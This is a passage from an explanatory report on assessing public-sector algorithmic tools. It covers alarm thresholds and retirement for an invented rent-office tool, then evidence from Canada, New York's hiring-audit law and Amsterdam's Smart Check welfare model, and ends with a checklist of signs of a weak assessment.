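Lowering the threshold from nine errors to seven lets the office detect a doubled error rate little more than a week sooner and prevents about five wrong recommendations each time the rate doubles. It also takes eight more working days a year, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously after four false ones. The office could use both thresholds, rerunning the fixed test at seven errors, which takes almost no effort, and following the emergency plan at nine.

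With the alarm set at nine errors, there is a 26% chance that it will not have sounded three weeks after the rate doubles. If the rate rises only to 12%, the average wait is nearly nine weeks. The office should therefore also count errors by quarter. It would expect about 50 at the old rate and 75 at 12%. A quarterly alarm set at 66 would sound falsely in only 1% or 2% of quarters at the old rate, and would catch the rise to 12% nearly nine times in ten.

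The calculation is less reliable when errors come in groups. If twenty tenants of one building send the same unusual letter from their landlord, one misunderstanding could set off the alarm. The office should still look into it, since twenty households may be about to lose their homes.

### Retiring the tool

The office will eventually stop using the tool. According to TC260, an organisation might retire an application because it is badly out of date, has serious problems that repairs can't solve, or no longer fits the organisation's work. The organisation should assess the retirement, including whether it is necessary and feasible and whom it would affect, and then write a plan.

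When the rent office retires the tool, its first task is to hand the tool's work over to caseworkers. At any time, about 190 applications are on hold while the office waits for a reply to a "query" letter. Each needs a caseworker to take it over, or it may stay on hold after the tool is gone. If another tool will replace the old one, the new tool needs its own assessment, and the old one should keep running until the new one has passed its tests.

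The office then cancels every account and access key so that nobody keeps using the tool informally. It should require the software firm to delete its copies of the applications and scanned text, and to confirm this in writing. The office has no model files to destroy, because the AI company runs the model. It keeps the output log for the period it has already set, and deletes the 300 test files unless it has a lawful reason to use them for the next tool. It should also remove old "query" marks from the city's fraud-detection program.

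TC260 recommends sharing the retirement plan with users, partners and the authorities, a list that again omits the applicants. The office should write to everyone with an open case, in their own language, to say who is handling it now and whether they will wait longer. It should also tell the advice charities, because some of them may still be putting the court date in the first line for a tool that is no longer in use.

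## Judging an assessment: evidence on what works in practice

The rent office is invented, so it can't show whether real assessments protect people. Canada, New York City and Dutch cities have produced assessments or audits for years, and researchers have studied some of them. None of the studies described here compares organisations that had to assess their applications with similar ones that did not, so they can't show how much harm the assessments prevented. They do show whether organisations carry out the assessments and how well. One Dutch case also shows what happened when a city followed nearly all the usual advice.

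### Few assessments, and hard to find

Canada's federal departments have had to assess their automated decision systems since 2019. The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August 2024, or four to five a year across the whole government. Departments may have ignored the requirement, or they may have had few systems that fell under it. Finding out which would take a complete list of their systems.

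New York City has no such list for its own agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up audit by the state comptroller, who had made recommendations in 2023. The city had only partly carried them out by April 2026. Agencies still decide which tools to report, risk assessments are voluntary or consultative, and the public has no formal way to raise concerns. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due to take on some of this work by June. By September the city had budgeted six posts for the office but had announced nothing more about its plans.

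Even when an assessment exists, outsiders may struggle to see it. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for the impact assessments of their algorithms. Eight missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request. The delays may only mean that their legal departments are slow, but an applicant whose payment has stopped can't wait months to learn how the office tested its tool.

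### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool for race and sex bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The audit is much narrower than an application assessment, but the published summaries let outsiders check the work.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken New York City's AI hiring law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets that test if the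 employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors. An employer that claims to weigh the tool's score and the CV equally therefore needs no audit, and outsiders can't check the claim.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. New York City's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

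The true figures could be worse, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 people in the example did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 were women who advanced, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. Under the worst assumption, which they consider unlikely, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resemble the others, the share is still 28%.

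Some audits contained little information about the employer that published them. Most reports used data from real applicants, but 16% used test data, which in one case included randomly generated scores. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the same supplier, HireVue, appear to include results from the same analyses. This is similar to the rent office publishing an average error rate from ten other cities.

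The city caught few of these problems. According to DLA Piper, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective in December 2025. The responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

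For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that New York's law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law requires independent auditors and publication, which reformers often ask for, but neither helps much if the employer decides whether the law applies and the auditor can't get the data.

### What organisations do without a set method

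The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. The AI Act's duties did not apply yet, so these organisations weren't breaking it. Although 38 interviews can't represent all of Europe, they give some idea of what organisations do on their own initiative.

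Much of the assessment was informal. One user of a tool for asylum cases called it an "unspoken premise" that the tool did not compromise the right to asylum. An employer checked its system for bias by sex and age, which raised awareness but led to no new measures. The deployer of an AI system used in schools described a letter telling parents that the system's analyses were "completely objective", although there was no formal way to complain about the results. People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

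Many respondents asked for a template or a checklist. That would help them remember the questions, but in the earlier Dutch pilots, organisations with a full method still often did not know when an answer was good enough. An assessor could learn to judge this by comparing old assessments with what happened later, but there is little material for such comparisons. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes that independent evaluations of such systems in use are comparatively rare.

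### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam investigates some applications for social assistance before it pays. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, which can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to develop Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project in detail.

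Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm had helped the national government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex or nationality. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

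The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment for Smart Check. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. Its criticism led the city to remove several variables, including age. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop altogether, because it considered scoring every applicant disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

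In the first test, on recent applications and without consequences for the applicants, the model was biased against people with a foreign nationality. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
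| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the second measure, but Dutch applicants fare worse on the third because flags against them are more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases with errors counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the person had a Western one. For cases without errors, they did the reverse. Most of the gap by nationality disappeared. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for that. The city wrote in the public register that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

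The pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias had reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

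"Inconclusive" is a plausible result for a pilot of this size. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would then mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

There were probably too many investigations because the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained the reversed bias.

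The project team wanted about another year, but in November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the assessment fail or succeed?

One reason to call the assessment process a failure is that the model passed three assessments and was approved by several expert bodies, then fell short on real applicants. The people it was meant to assess had asked the city to stop more than a year before the pilot. Their main argument was that the project was disproportionate, which did not depend on any test result. Members of the elected city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, later recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid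 for more personal contact with residents.

The case for calling this a success is that the city found the problem early and acted on it. It measured bias before launch, limited the pilot and gave journalists several versions of the model. When the results came in, someone with the authority to stop the project did so, despite the years of work. Some of the roughly 1,600 people in the pilot were investigated needlessly, but the harm was far smaller than in the childcare scandal.

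Both readings are partly right. The tests and the pilot worked, but the approvals gave too much weight to good results on old files. The city also did not decide whether it should score benefit applicants at all until it had paid for a model to do it. An assessment that began with this question might have led the city to the same decision in 2022 at a fraction of the cost.

Stopping also had a drawback, because the city returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Assessors who compare a tool only with a perfect standard may end up keeping an old process that is just as unfair.

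### Objections that better design can meet

One objection is that the assessor has an interest in approval, and the evidence supports this. One New York auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm with a "failed" result. Riehle notes that self-assessment also leaves room for minimal compliance. Hiring an outsider is not enough, because New York's auditors were already outsiders. The reviewer also needs the test files and should report to someone other than the project's manager.

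Rotterdam's audit office published a very critical report on the city's algorithms in 2021 and later examined them again at the city council's request. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI deel 2* describes the second verdict as considerably milder. This is encouraging because it is what we would expect if repeated outside review improved practice, but one city can't prove that it does.

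Filling in forms also becomes routine, and after many assessments staff will be copying earlier answers. Organisations can reduce this by asking fewer questions and requiring answers that staff cannot copy, such as an error rate from a new test. An expert told FRA that their organisation's assessment model covers 50 fundamental rights, but that they first exclude those irrelevant to the system. This leaves more time for the relevant ones.

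Small deployers often lack skill and information. They can share a tester and a method, as long as each supplies its own files and gets its own results. For example, ten towns that use the same rent tool could hire one person to test it for all of them. Keeping each deployer's results separate avoids a problem with the pooling in New York, where readers often couldn't tell which results belonged to which employer. Sharing a tester won't reveal what a supplier keeps secret about its model's training, but local tests can still show how often the tool is wrong.

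The complaint that assessments come too late is the easiest to address. A council can withhold development funding until it has seen the purpose, the alternatives and the objections of the people affected. In Amsterdam, IJmker's questions would then have come before development instead of after it.

### Objections that remain

Any assessment, however it is designed, slows down useful applications to some extent. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided AI hiring tools because of the law, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. Whether that was a loss depends on how good the tools were.

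When a review delays a good tool, people miss out on its benefits. The rent tool was expected to tell 3,000 applicants a year about a missing document 12 working days sooner, so a three-month review would deny that benefit to 750 of them. A quick screening lets harmless tools avoid the delay, but high-risk tools will always have to wait. The review is worth the delay if it prevents enough evictions, which the office can only estimate beforehand.

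General agents are harder to assess, because nobody can list everything that staff will ask them to do. The office can instead describe what an agent is able to do. If the agent can read files but not send letters or change records, the assessors have a limited set of actions to study, and they can check a sample of real tasks every month. This works less well as the permissions grow. If an agent may use email, records and payments for any purpose, the office can't assess it in advance, so it should withhold some of those permissions or not use the agent.

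Some harm also becomes visible only in use. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts points out that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. A silent trial can reveal some of it in advance, but it can't show how caseworkers will treat the people the tool flags.

Finally, people disagree about what is acceptable. Amsterdam's officials and its Participation Council could have agreed on every error rate and still disagreed about whether to score people who ask for help. IJmker called such questions "something you cannot put into a checkbox". An assessment can't settle them, but it can record both positions and name the politician who chose between them.

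### Signs of a weak assessment

A reviewer who has never seen the application can still check the assessment for common weaknesses. Most of these take a few minutes:

| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| The text would fit any application | Replace the tool's name with that of a different tool. If the text still makes sense, the assessors have not described this one |
| No measure changed | Compare the first design with the final one, and ask which finding led to each change |
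| No group named | Ask which group has the worst error rate, and what it is |
| No test on local data | Ask how many of the test files came from this organisation, and from which months |
| Missing data ignored | Count the people whose group is unknown, and recalculate as if they had all fared badly |
| No comparison with present practice | Ask for the error rate of the staff who do the work now |
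| No result that would stop the project | Look for a limit with a date earlier than the test |
| No owner | Ring the person named beside a measure, and ask what they did about it last month |
| No reply to critics | Find the strongest objection from an affected person, and read the answer |

For the third check, the reviewer should also ask which groups the assessors considered and left out, and why. Amsterdam named several groups and tested them carefully, but parents were not among them.

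One sign alone does not prove that an assessment is bad. An office that assesses a grammar checker may change nothing because nothing needed changing, and it can explain that in one sentence. If several signs appear together, the reviewer should send the document back before reading the rest.

Smart Check would have passed most of these checks. The city had removed variables, tested groups on its own applications, measured its caseworkers' bias and decided to continue only if there was no discrimination. A reviewer who approved the assessment on those grounds in early 2023 would have judged it correctly, but would still have needed the pilot to learn how the model behaved.
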